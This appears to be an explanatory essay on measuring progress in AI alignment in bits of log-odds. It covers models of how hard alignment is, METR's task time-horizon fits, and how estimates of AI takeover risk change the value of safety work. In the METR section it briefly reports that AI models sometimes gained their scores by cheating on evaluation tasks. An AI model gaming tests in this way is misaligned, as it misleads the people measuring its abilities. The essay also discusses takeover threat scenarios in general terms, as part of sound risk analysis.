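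How surprised each person is also matters. Christiano's breakthrough gives researchers a new tool, but it also suggests that the remaining problems are more tractable than people had thought. Anyone who expected it has already counted some of its value. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and gives the breakthrough an even chance. If her estimate falls to 10% when the breakthrough arrives, it would have risen to 30% without it, because the two possibilities have to average 20%. The news moves her estimate by 1.17 bits, but the difference between having the breakthrough and not having it is 1.95 bits. For a colleague who had thought the breakthrough almost impossible, the two numbers would be nearly equal.

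### Changing the shape of luck

Kwa's conclusion depends on luck following a logistic distribution, the only distribution that produces exact agreement. If a given step adds the same log-odds from every starting point, then log-odds rise linearly with m, so the chance of success must be a logistic function of m.

There is no particular reason to think that luck in alignment research is logistic. If the quality of the effort were the sum of many small independent influences, it would be closer to a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. If a few rare events could change everything, large surprises would be more common than under either curve. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is an extreme example. The table shows what the same 0.7-unit step does under each of them:

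| Distribution of luck | Threshold 2 units above | Bits gained | Threshold 6 units above | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, s = 1 | 11.9% to 21.4% | 1.01 | 0.25% to 0.50% | 1.01 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.3% to 9.7% | 2.2 | 1 in a billion to 58 in a billion | 5.9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.81 | 13.5% to 23.7% | 0.99 | 0.047% to 0.17% | 1.9 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 14.8% to 20.9% | 0.61 | 5.3% to 5.9% | 0.19 |

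With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the step is worth 2.2 bits to the more hopeful person and 5.9 to the pessimist, so they no longer agree. This comparison is a little unfair to Kwa, because the normal curve in the second row is much narrower than a logistic distribution with s = 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.81. After the third row corrects for this, the hopeful person's figure returns to almost exactly one bit, but the pessimist's is still nearly twice as large.

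The difference comes from the tails. Far from the threshold, the logistic distribution cuts the chance of success by roughly the same factor for each additional unit of distance, so each unit of progress raises it by roughly that factor. Under the normal distribution the factor grows with distance, which makes progress worth more bits to people who think they are further away. Under a heavy-tailed distribution progress is worth fewer bits to those people, because when success already depends on an enormous stroke of luck, reducing the distance from 6 units to 5.3 barely changes the odds. Something similar happens if the difficulty of alignment could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

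For the probabilities in Christiano's example, the choice of curve matters less. If luck is normally distributed and the two people agree on its spread, a breakthrough that cuts the optimist's risk from 20% to 10% cuts the pessimist's from 99% to 97.0%, a gain of 1.6 bits. Under the logistic model, the pessimist's risk falls to 97.8%, a gain of 1.17 bits. Nobody can judge the future of AI finely enough to tell 97.0% from 97.8%. The gap in bits widens as the pessimist becomes more extreme. For someone who gives success one chance in a million, the same breakthrough would be worth 3.0 bits under the normal curve and still 1.17 under the logistic.

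Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 99% could plausibly roughly agree on progress in bits, provided they agree on the size of the step and the spread of luck. Rough agreement between either of them and someone who thinks the chance of success is one in a million is much less plausible, because the answer then depends on the far tail of a distribution that nobody has observed.

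### Are the estimates good enough for the arithmetic?

Raemon had a more basic doubt about whether the mathematics was useful. Log-odds might make calculations easier if people were measuring precise probabilities, but Raemon had not seen anyone argue about the chance of success rigorously enough for that to help. Raemon also asked whether log-odds had ever helped in anyone's conversations. The replies explained the idea with hypothetical examples involving locks, shores and breakthroughs. Raemon found that these made the mathematics clearer, but they did not show that anyone's estimates were rigorous enough to use it.

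Rounding alone can make the number of bits unreliable. Suppose both people in Christiano's example round to the nearest whole percentage. The optimist's fall from 20% to 10% is then worth between 1.05 and 1.30 bits. The pessimist's fall from 99% to 98% could be worth almost nothing, if the risk went from just above 98.5% to just below it, or as much as 2.35 bits, if it went from 99.5% to 97.5%. So even if the pessimist's reasoning is perfect, readers can learn very little about the number of bits from the stated probabilities.

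A pessimist can avoid this by directly estimating how many times the breakthrough multiplies the odds of survival. The commenter with the lock made a related point, that people can often judge what one piece of evidence means without settling everything else they believe. It is unclear whether they can judge this multiplier to within a factor of two. If one person says "twice" and another says "four times", their estimates differ by one bit, as much as the entire breakthrough contributes in Christiano's example.

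Christiano also thought, tentatively, that bits give people better intuitions about the sizes of effects and make it easier to compare projects. Comparing projects takes less precision than putting a value on each one. In the threshold model, a project that improves quality by 1.4 units adds twice as many bits as one that improves it by 0.7, so two people who disagree about the spread s would still agree on the ratio. Under the other distributions they might disagree about the ratio, but they would rank the projects the same way, since more quality always means a better chance. Percentage points would give the same ranking, so people who only want a ranking don't need log-odds.

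## How the answer changes with the assumed difficulty of alignment

A ranking of projects doesn't measure how much the best one would help. That depends on how hard alignment is, and people's guesses about this differ enormously. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a chart of these guesses, with five labels in order of difficulty: Trivial, Steam Engine, Apollo, P vs NP and Impossible. (P vs NP is the mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.) Anthropic's curve peaks between Steam Engine and Apollo, with a second peak near Impossible.

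### The chart in person-years

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay by a LessWrong writer named Roger, tries to attach quantities to the labels. Roger asked AI models for rough estimates of the work that each project took, and of the work that people have put into AI safety and alignment since 2001:

| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | about 1700 to 1900 |
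| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P vs NP, projected total | 6,000 to 60,000 | 1971 onwards |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 2001 to 2026 |

For steam engines, Roger counted only safety work, because for a long time the engines worked well but were prone to exploding. P vs NP is about the same size on the chart as steam engine safety, so the chart doesn't simply measure effort. Roger thinks that beyond Apollo, it measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking that money can't buy.

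Roger takes about 10,000 person-years as the middle of the range for alignment. Steam engine safety had received that much work by the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry had received it by about 1950, when Wernher von Braun's team in the United States had test-fired most of its captured German V-2s and was starting to design an upgrade. Roger thinks alignment is less finished than steam engine safety was at that point but further along than rocketry was, so he places it between Steam Engine and Apollo and guesses that it is 10% to 20% done.

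If those percentages are shares of the total effort, alignment needs 50,000 to 100,000 person-years in total, which is 2.3 to 3.3 more doublings of the work done so far. This estimate uses the middle of the range for past work. Using the whole range widens the total to between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years.

The person-year counts are uncertain. Two of the AI models' estimates for alignment don't overlap, and Roger could find no clear reason why. Boiler inspectors make up more than half of the steam engine total. Excluding them, the total for inventing and engineering safe steam engines is at most about 9,500 person-years, which work on alignment may already have exceeded.

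### Why Roger is fairly hopeful

Roger's estimate depends more on how far he thinks the field has come than on the person-years. Much of his optimism comes from large language models. Researchers used to worry that someone would have to write human values into a formula, which would be hopeless because the values are so intricate. Language models learn about human values from human text, and Roger considers them better than people at answering questions about them. But he says the danger of extinction, the outcome he fears most, comes from an AI that doesn't care what people want, not from one that doesn't understand it. This progress alone therefore does little to reduce that danger.

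Roger also doubts that controlling something very clever takes a mechanism too clever for it to understand. He uses himself as an example: he knows that he evolved to bond with his family through hormones such as oxytocin, and thinks he could probably have rebelled, but has chosen not to. The experience of one contented person is weak evidence about superintelligence, and Roger concedes a "vast and dangerous gap" between it and a tested method.

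The main objection Roger considers is that alignment is a problem like P vs NP. He says anyone who thinks so must believe that much current work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that success needs some abstract advance that few if any people are working on. In that case, most of the 10,000 person-years would contribute little. Roger replies that safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions, but he can't rule the objection out.

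Another problem with his comparison is that engineers learned to make boilers safe partly by studying boilers that had exploded, and the Apollo engineers could crash unmanned rockets first. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence leaves no chance to try again, a person-year of alignment work may achieve less than a person-year of work on boiler safety or Apollo.

### Two curves of success against effort

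A belief about how difficult alignment is implies a curve of the chance of success against effort. Let E be the total effort people put in and R the effort alignment requires. Alignment succeeds if E is at least R, which is the threshold model with effort in place of quality. The chance of success is then the probability one assigns to R being at most E.

Suppose somebody has no idea how large R is between a minimum and a maximum, and spreads her belief evenly over the orders of magnitude. Her chance of success is

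P = log(E / R_min) / log(R_max / R_min)

If the effort needed to solve alignment is equally likely to fall within any doubling across a million-fold range, each doubling of effort adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success, because the range contains 19.9 doublings. The gains in log-odds are far from equal. Going from 5% to 10% adds 1.08 bits, while going from 50% to 55% adds 0.29 bits.

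Each doubling of effort raises the chance of success more when the range of possible difficulty is narrower. If someone thinks alignment needs more than the 10,000 person-years already spent, but no more than the 3.5 million spent on Apollo, the range spans 8.5 doublings and each adds 12 percentage points. If she also gives a 30% chance that alignment is impossible, each doubling adds 8 points and the chance of success never exceeds 70%.

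The alternative is to assume that log-odds rise in proportion to the logarithm of effort. If E₅₀ is the effort that gives an even chance, and each doubling adds k bits, then

odds of success = (E / E₅₀)^k

This describes somebody who has a best guess about the difficulty and considers other values less likely the further they are from it. The next table starts both curves at 5% and sets k to 1.08, so that they agree about the first doubling:

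| Doublings of effort | Chance if difficulty is evenly spread | Bits added by the last doubling | Chance if every doubling adds 1.08 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.08 | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.67 | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.42 | 51% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.36 | 69% |

Two people could agree that the chance of success is 5% and that the next doubling would raise it to 10%, but still disagree by 39 percentage points about the chance after five doublings.

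### Adding effort at low and at middling chances

On the evenly spread curve, doubling the effort raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, whether that chance starts at 5% or 50%. On the logistic curve, doubling the effort raises it by 5 points from 5% and by 18 points from 50%. Someone who accepts the logistic curve therefore has much more reason to push for a doubling when the chance is near 50%.

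But each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. If the first takes 10,000 person-years, the fourth takes 80,000. Per 10,000 person-years, the first four doublings add 5.0, 2.5, 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points on the evenly spread curve, and 5.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.2 on the other. Whichever curve is right, a fixed amount of work raises the chance of success most early on, when that chance is still low.

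This seems to contradict Coral, who told Amber that small improvements to a nearly hopeless project are hardly worth making. Coral's advice holds only if the curve is steeper, with a larger k. The gain in probability from a little more effort is proportional to k·p(1 − p)/E, which rises with effort only while p is below (k − 1)/(2k). That threshold is below 4% for k = 1.08 and is 37.5% for k = 4. With k = 4 and a starting chance of 0.1%, three doublings of effort raise the chance to 1.6%, 20% and 80%. The doublings add 1.5, 9.4 and 15 percentage points per 10,000 person-years, so early effort adds little unless more follows.

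A steep curve assumes we know fairly precisely how much effort alignment needs. With k = 4, the effort that gives a 90% chance of success is only three times the effort that gives a 10% chance, while with k = 1.08 it is 59 times. Nobody currently knows to within a factor of three how much work alignment needs, and Roger's own range for the work already done spans a factor of seven. With this much uncertainty about the difficulty, a low chance of success isn't enough reason to dismiss extra effort.

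An earlier attempt to draw such a curve put time on the horizontal axis. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate the problem would take about 50 years to solve. McAleese expected easy discoveries to run out but the number of researchers to grow, and guessed that together these would make the risk fall in a roughly straight line.

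The estimated risk from AI falls by one percentage point a year, which is a straight line in probability but not in log-odds. The drop from 50% to 49% in the first year is a change of 0.06 bits, while the drop from 2% to 1% is a change of 1.01 bits. If total effort doubles every five years, one point a year equals five points per doubling, the same rate as spreading the difficulty evenly on a logarithmic scale over a million-fold range. McAleese used the estimate to ask whether delaying superintelligence would reduce overall risk. A year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about one point and add only about 0.0001 points of risk from natural disasters such as asteroids. Engineered diseases and other new technologies could make waiting more dangerous, so the case for delay depends on whether their risk grows by less than a point a year.

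### A logistic curve fitted to data

All these curves come from judgement, whereas METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits a logistic curve to AI agents' actual successes and failures on a set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as a task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, about a thousand runs in all.

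Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original fit as

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β·log₂ t

where t is the length of the task for a person and p is the AI's chance of success. METR chooses the α and β for each AI under which the observed results are most likely, giving less weight to large families of similar tasks. It assumes, in other words, that each doubling of task length takes away the same amount of log-odds.

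The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length t at which p is one half. The log-odds are zero there, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.386/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope β. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. Doubling the slope would reduce the ratio to 2.2. A slope below 0.25 would make the ratio at least 47, and if most models' slopes on a benchmark are that low, METR considers the link between task length and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

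A slope of 0.6 means that an AI's log-odds of success fall by 0.87 bits each time the task doubles in length. The same slope also determines how much the AI's chance of success at a given task rises as its horizon grows.

Models' 50% horizons were under an hour in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added tasks that take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the original plot, the horizon had doubled every four months. A model with a 24-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% chance of success at tasks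 of about 4.8 hours. A year of progress at the original pace would add 2.6 bits to the log-odds on any given task, enough to raise a 20% chance to 60%.

### What it takes to fit the curve

Six runs are too few to measure an AI's chance of success on a task precisely. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error after six runs is 20 percentage points. If it is 99%, there is a 94% chance that all six runs succeed, but that result would hardly distinguish the AI from one at 98%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

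A good fit needs many different tasks as well as repeated runs of the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would have added little information about the first two groups.

Long tasks used to be scarce, which made estimates of the best models' time horizons very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

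A few results at one end can also shift the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve at shorter lengths too.

The human times are also uncertain, which makes any single horizon much less secure than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a slope of 0.6, that shift would change the log-odds by about one bit.

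The straight line in log-odds is an approximation. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. The curve of alignment success against effort might have a similar flat stretch, but nobody has the data to find it.

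### The exponential alternative

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve partly by programming. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 of the site's problems. They measured a problem's length by the geometric mean of the five fastest human solving times.

They tested an exponential curve, p = e^(ct), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and c is negative. The curve follows from assuming that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting through each hour. In the best fit for GPT-5.4, the chance of success halves with every 4.07 hours of human time, falling by about 16% of its remaining value each hour. METR's logistic curve, fitted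 to the same attempts, gives a 50% horizon of 4.28 hours.

An exponential and a logistic curve that match at both 50% and 80% chances of success diverge on longer problems. For a problem ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the exponential gives a 0.1% chance of success and the logistic gives 5.6%, a difference of about six bits.

The Project Euler data can't show which curve is right at that distance, because only three or four of the 50 problems took the human solvers longer than the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The exponential fit well where there were data, explaining a median of 92% of the variation between groups of problems. But each fit used at most six groups, and any group in which a model solved nothing had to be dropped, since zero has no logarithm. Dropping those groups discards evidence from the hard end, where the curves differ most. Holmes and Schmitt also note that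 a Project Euler problem often depends on one good idea, which doesn't fit the assumption that mistakes accumulate steadily.

### Capability and alignment

METR's curve and the Project Euler curves describe whether an AI can do a task it is given, not what it would do if it had other goals and a chance to pursue them. A very capable AI could have a long time horizon whether or not it was aligned. METR's reviewers have to look for runs in which a model gained its score by cheating, and correct them, before the fit measures capability properly. Measured rates of bad behaviour come closer to measuring alignment, but they come from systems that people can still switch off. People may get only one attempt at aligning a system they can't switch off, so no one can fit a curve to the results in advance.

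Capability still affects the effort side of the alignment curves, because AI systems could do some of the work. Roger imagines them contributing millions of person-years within a few years, while people plan and check the work. The November results give some reason for caution. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

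Alignment research needs both work that a program can check and work that takes judgement. Adding a million person-years of AI labour to the 10,000 person-years done so far would double the total 6.7 times. If difficulty is spread evenly on a log scale over a million-fold range, that would raise the chance of success by 33 percentage points. If only a hundredth of the AI labour were useful, the total would double once, raising the chance by five points.

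## Choosing where to work when the chance of success is disputed

Someone choosing a career, a research topic or a charity usually adds only a little to the world's effort on alignment. How much that raises the probability of success depends on the slope of the logistic curve at humanity's current position, and people disagree about where that is.

### The slope of the curve

The slope is the derivative of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) with respect to the log-odds x:

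dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The last step works because 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is p and e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)) is 1 − p. For log-odds in bits, the slope is p(1 − p) multiplied by ln 2, or 0.693. A project that adds 0.1 bits multiplies the odds by 1.07, with these results:

| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Gain from 0.1 bits, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
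| 50% | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.07 |

The gain is roughly 25 times as large in the middle of the table as at either end, so a confident optimist and a confident pessimist would have almost equally little reason to take on the project. This holds only if the project adds 0.1 bits whatever the starting probability of success.

### A 60% risk against a 1% risk

In March 2025 two people on a forum compared how much the same work is worth at different levels of risk. They were discussing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The paper argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people should prepare for several problems besides an AI takeover, including AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons of mass destruction and digital beings that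 deserve moral consideration. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who wants a global moratorium on superintelligence, objected that a takeover was the default outcome and that the other problems would hardly arise if it happened.

Fin Moorhouse replied with an example in which person A puts the probability of a takeover at 60% and person B puts it at 1%. If work against takeover and work on the other problems are equally tractable and equally neglected, A should consider work against takeover 60 times as important as B does. A should consider the other work only 40/99, or about 0.4, times as important as B does, because it matters only if no takeover happens. A's preference for takeover work over the other work is therefore about 150 times as strong as B's (60 divided by 40/99), although Moorhouse thought the example made the disagreement less sharp than it seemed. This factor is exactly the ratio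 of their odds, a gap of 7.2 bits.

The factor of 60 holds if the work removes a fixed share of the risk. A project that removes 1% of the risk lowers A's estimate from 60% to 59.4% and B's from 1% to 0.99%, so the gain is 60 times as large for A. If the project instead shifts the log-odds by a small fixed amount, the gains are proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for B, and A values the project about 24 times as much as B does.

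Colbourn answered that his own estimate was about 90%, which made the factor 90. Under the fixed-share rule, going from 60% to 90% makes the work 50% more valuable. Under the log-odds rule, the same change cuts the work's value by more than half, and Colbourn should value the work only nine times as much as B does.

At 99% against 50%, the two rules give opposite answers. A person at 99% should value the work twice as much as a person at 50% under the fixed-share rule, but 25 times less under the log-odds rule. In general, for two risks q₁ and q₂, the difference between the slopes is

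q₂(1 − q₂) − q₁(1 − q₁) = (q₂ − q₁)(1 − q₁ − q₂)

If q₂ is the larger risk, this is positive as long as the two risks add up to less than 100%. In that case, the more worried person has more reason to do the work under both rules. If the risks add up to more than 100%, the two rules give different answers about who has more reason to do it.

### Which work follows which rule

The fixed-share rule suits safeguards that would stop a certain fraction of disasters whatever their cause, and campaigns to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. If a campaign raises the chance of a lasting halt from zero to 1%, it removes 1% of the risk, whether a superintelligence would be 99% or 5% likely to take over. Colbourn thought that not building superintelligence was the only viable way to avoid a takeover, so this rule fits the work he had in mind.

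The log-odds rule suits research that improves the quality of an effort when nobody knows how good it has to be, as in the threshold model. The fixed-share rule gives odd results for such research. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) applies it in a career calculator that assumes each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. For someone at 99% risk, one doubling would raise the chance of success from 1% to almost 6%, a gain of 2.6 bits of log-odds. For someone at 1% risk, it would add 0.07 bits. Few pessimists would agree that research is especially powerful in the high-risk world they believe in. Hazem, a first-year university student deciding on a career, took the 5% from a suggestion in a forum comment and says that nobody has measured it.

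Two other rules are possible. If success needs many separate things to go right, as with the twenty parts of the merchant drones, securing one of them multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, so the work is worth more to optimists. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* instead assumes that work cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, such as from 20% to 10% or from 70% to 60%. That would make sense if everyone agreed on how often one particular danger would decide the outcome, but a ten-point cut is impossible for someone who puts the initial risk at 1%.

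The next table gives the value of a small project to the more worried of two people, as a multiple of its value to the other:

| What the project changes by a fixed amount | 60% risk against 1% | 90% against 1% | 99% against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed | 60 | 90 | 2 |
| Log-odds of success | 24 | 9 | 0.04 |
| Factor multiplying the chance of success | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Percentage points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

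Two people who agree on their probabilities can therefore still disagree enormously about where to work, if they have different rules in mind.

### Karnofsky's place on the curve

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky argued that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the logistic curve. He imagined a future with very little of what Yudkowsky called dignity, in which the communities working on existential risk from AI hardly grow and have no surprising insights, and still gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He thought that many outcomes were possible, that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation, and that every improvement raises the odds.

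Karnofsky's hopeful story has two stages. In the first, companies build AI systems of roughly human ability that do what their makers intend. He thought this might be easy. A model trained on vast amounts of human text may already have the concept of doing what a supervisor is hoping for, and a little more training might make it act that way. Simple precautions could help, such as training some AIs to look for dangers in others. In the second stage, aligned systems would outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use them for more alignment research, for convincing demonstrations of danger, or for finding and patching security holes.

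Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might pass human level too fast for the aligned systems to help. Human-level ability might be very hard to get without ambitious goals that people didn't intend. A few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely. If they are independent and each is just under 50% likely, the chance that all three are false is about one in eight, which is close to his 10%. This is only a rough check, since humanity might survive even if one of the objections were true.

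One of his reasons for hope has weakened. He considered it favourable that the leading models of early 2023 got nearly all their training from predicting text and very little from reinforcement learning. He guessed that the share of reinforcement learning would grow, and AI companies have since made it a much larger part of training.

Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't require success to be likely. If the chance of success is 10%, adding 0.1 bits to the log-odds raises it by 0.64 percentage points, nine times as much as at 1%. His view also makes more kinds of work useful. People who expect to lose without a miracle tend to think the only useful work is buying time and supporting brilliant people with unexpected ideas. Karnofsky thought security, monitoring and safety standards would also help, as would people who communicate well and have a good reputation with regulators.

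### Acting as if in the middle

Someone torn between Yudkowsky's and Karnofsky's views can plan without deciding who is right. Suppose she gives equal credence to a 1% and a 50% chance that alignment succeeds. A project that adds 0.1 bits in either case would raise the chance of success by 0.07 percentage points in the 1% case and 1.73 points in the 50% case. Her expected gain is the average, 0.90 points, and 96% of it comes from the 50% case. She can therefore compare projects of this kind more or less as if the chance of success were 50%.

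The argument works even if she thinks the 50% world is unlikely. The two worlds contribute equally to the expected gain when her credence in the 50% world is about 4%. If the chance of success in the grim world is 0.1% instead of 1%, there is less to gain by planning for that world, and the figure drops to 0.4%.

*Different senses of alignment by default* makes a similar argument about "affectable worlds", its term for those where human choices make the most difference. It sets out five views of alignment, from guaranteed to nearly impossible. In the second most difficult, success takes special effort, but no more than people could realistically make. The writer puts the probability of this world a bit below 50% but thinks it may account for most of the expected value of working on alignment. Extra effort is largely unnecessary in the easier worlds, and in the hardest one the only remedy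 is to restrict AI development, which is very hard to coordinate.

Averaging the two chances of success before looking up the slope gives the wrong answer. Our undecided person has an overall chance of 25.5%, at which 0.1 bits would add 1.34 points, about 50% more than the correct 0.90. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* explains why with the example of a council vote. Lobbying seems more worthwhile when the vote is close than when the result is more or less settled, even if an outsider can't tell which way. If alignment were equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 99.9% chance of success, the overall chance would be 50%, but 0.1 bits would add only 0.007 points.

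The argument for favoring the middle of the curve also depends on the log-odds rule. For someone undecided between the two worlds, a project that removes the same share of the risk in both does two thirds of its expected good in the 1% world, because the risk there is 99% rather than 50%. An undecided person therefore has reason to judge technical research as if the chance of success were 50%, and a campaign for a halt as if it were 1%. The two kinds of work might also conflict. *Different senses of alignment by default* warns that policies designed for the hardest world may be counterproductive in a more tractable one.

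A project may also add more bits in one world than in another. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios, with an estimated takeover risk of 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E, and recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. The slope alone wouldn't justify this choice, because the curve is almost three times as steep at 75% as at 7%, which favors Plan E over Plan A. But in Plan E almost nobody is making a dedicated effort to reduce the risk, so a new safety technique might add no bits because nobody would use it. In Plan D, a small team inside the company has at least some computing power to work with. Greenblatt thinks effort in Plan E should go into building political will.

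### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky dealt with a cruder version of this argument in the "death with dignity" post. An imagined questioner has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, and proposes to act as if it will work, since otherwise everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replied that people who reason like this go on to assume away each new unpleasant fact, on the grounds that they would be doomed if it were true. Before long they are planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one. He wrote that if expected utility ever did justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one such assumption in their life.

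But the undecided person above has not assumed anything. She weights each world by her credence in it, keeps the 1% world in the sum, and still expects alignment to fail about three times in four. If her project turns out to need four more lucky breaks with a 50% chance each, she divides her expected gain by 16, and it falls from 0.90 points to 0.06. Yudkowsky's objection applies to someone who leaves out these factors, and he is probably right that many people do. (He offers no evidence for this beyond his own observation.)

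His reply is a stronger objection to the inputs. The 96% is a share of the gain, so it would stay the same even after the four lucky breaks had reduced the total gain to almost nothing. She can use it to choose which world to plan for, but not to judge whether the plan is worth the trouble. Her credence in the 50% world is also a guess, and she has strong motives to guess high. If Yudkowsky is right to discount promising plans as steeply as he does, many worlds that look like even odds belong near the bottom of the curve, and her credence in the 50% world might fall below the 4% at which the argument reverses. The calculation can't settle whether it does, because that credence is one of its inputs.

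She should also assume the 50% world only when choosing projects. For decisions that don't affect alignment, such as how much to save for old age, she should use her overall estimate of 25.5%.

### One person's chance of making a difference

One person will probably add far less than 0.1 bits. Critics sometimes call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Defenders often reply that the comparison fails because P(doom) is high. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) thinks both sides are wrong.

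Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the chance that handing over your wallet would change the outcome is tiny. A defender of AI safety work therefore has to show that the chance of averting doom is high enough, which a high P(doom) doesn't show.

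Thornley believes the chance is high enough even for one individual, who is at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if each of four people had a one in ten chance of persuading the next, the message would get through once in 10,000 attempts, and the president would still have to do something useful with it.

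A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that people who cite a high P(doom) are often talking about what governments or society should do. Thornley agreed that the argument is much safer in that form, since few people doubt that the world as a whole could greatly reduce the risk if it is high. He considered the missing premise far too doubtful to leave unstated when the argument is about what an individual should do.

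*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the chance that one more person in the field would prevent an existential catastrophe. It measures this in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of such a catastrophe. One of its models assumes that 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with the reduction growing with the logarithm of the workforce. Starting from about 350 people, one more averts 49 microdooms, or a chance of about one in 20,000 of preventing a catastrophe. Another model assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk linearly by 10 points, which gives 10 microdooms per added person. By 2025 the field had about 1,100 people, according to a count that Hazem cites. At that size, the logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms for the next person.

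Hazem's assumptions give a much smaller number. A new graduate adds the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work to a field total of about 15,000 years, and 30% of that contribution would not have happened otherwise. If each doubling of the total removes 5% of the risk, the graduate averts about 0.02 microdooms at the calculator's original default risk of 0.75%. Hazem attributed that default to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, until one of its members pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. At 25%, the graduate averts about 0.6 microdooms. Hazem has since warned that other numbers in the post are probably wrong too.

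Another commenter on Thornley's post argued that the mugging comparison fails if many people's small contributions together change P(doom) substantially. In the logarithmic model, growth from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by about 6 percentage points, an average of 6 microdooms per added person. If all the added people had stayed away because their individual chances were so small, that reduction would be lost.

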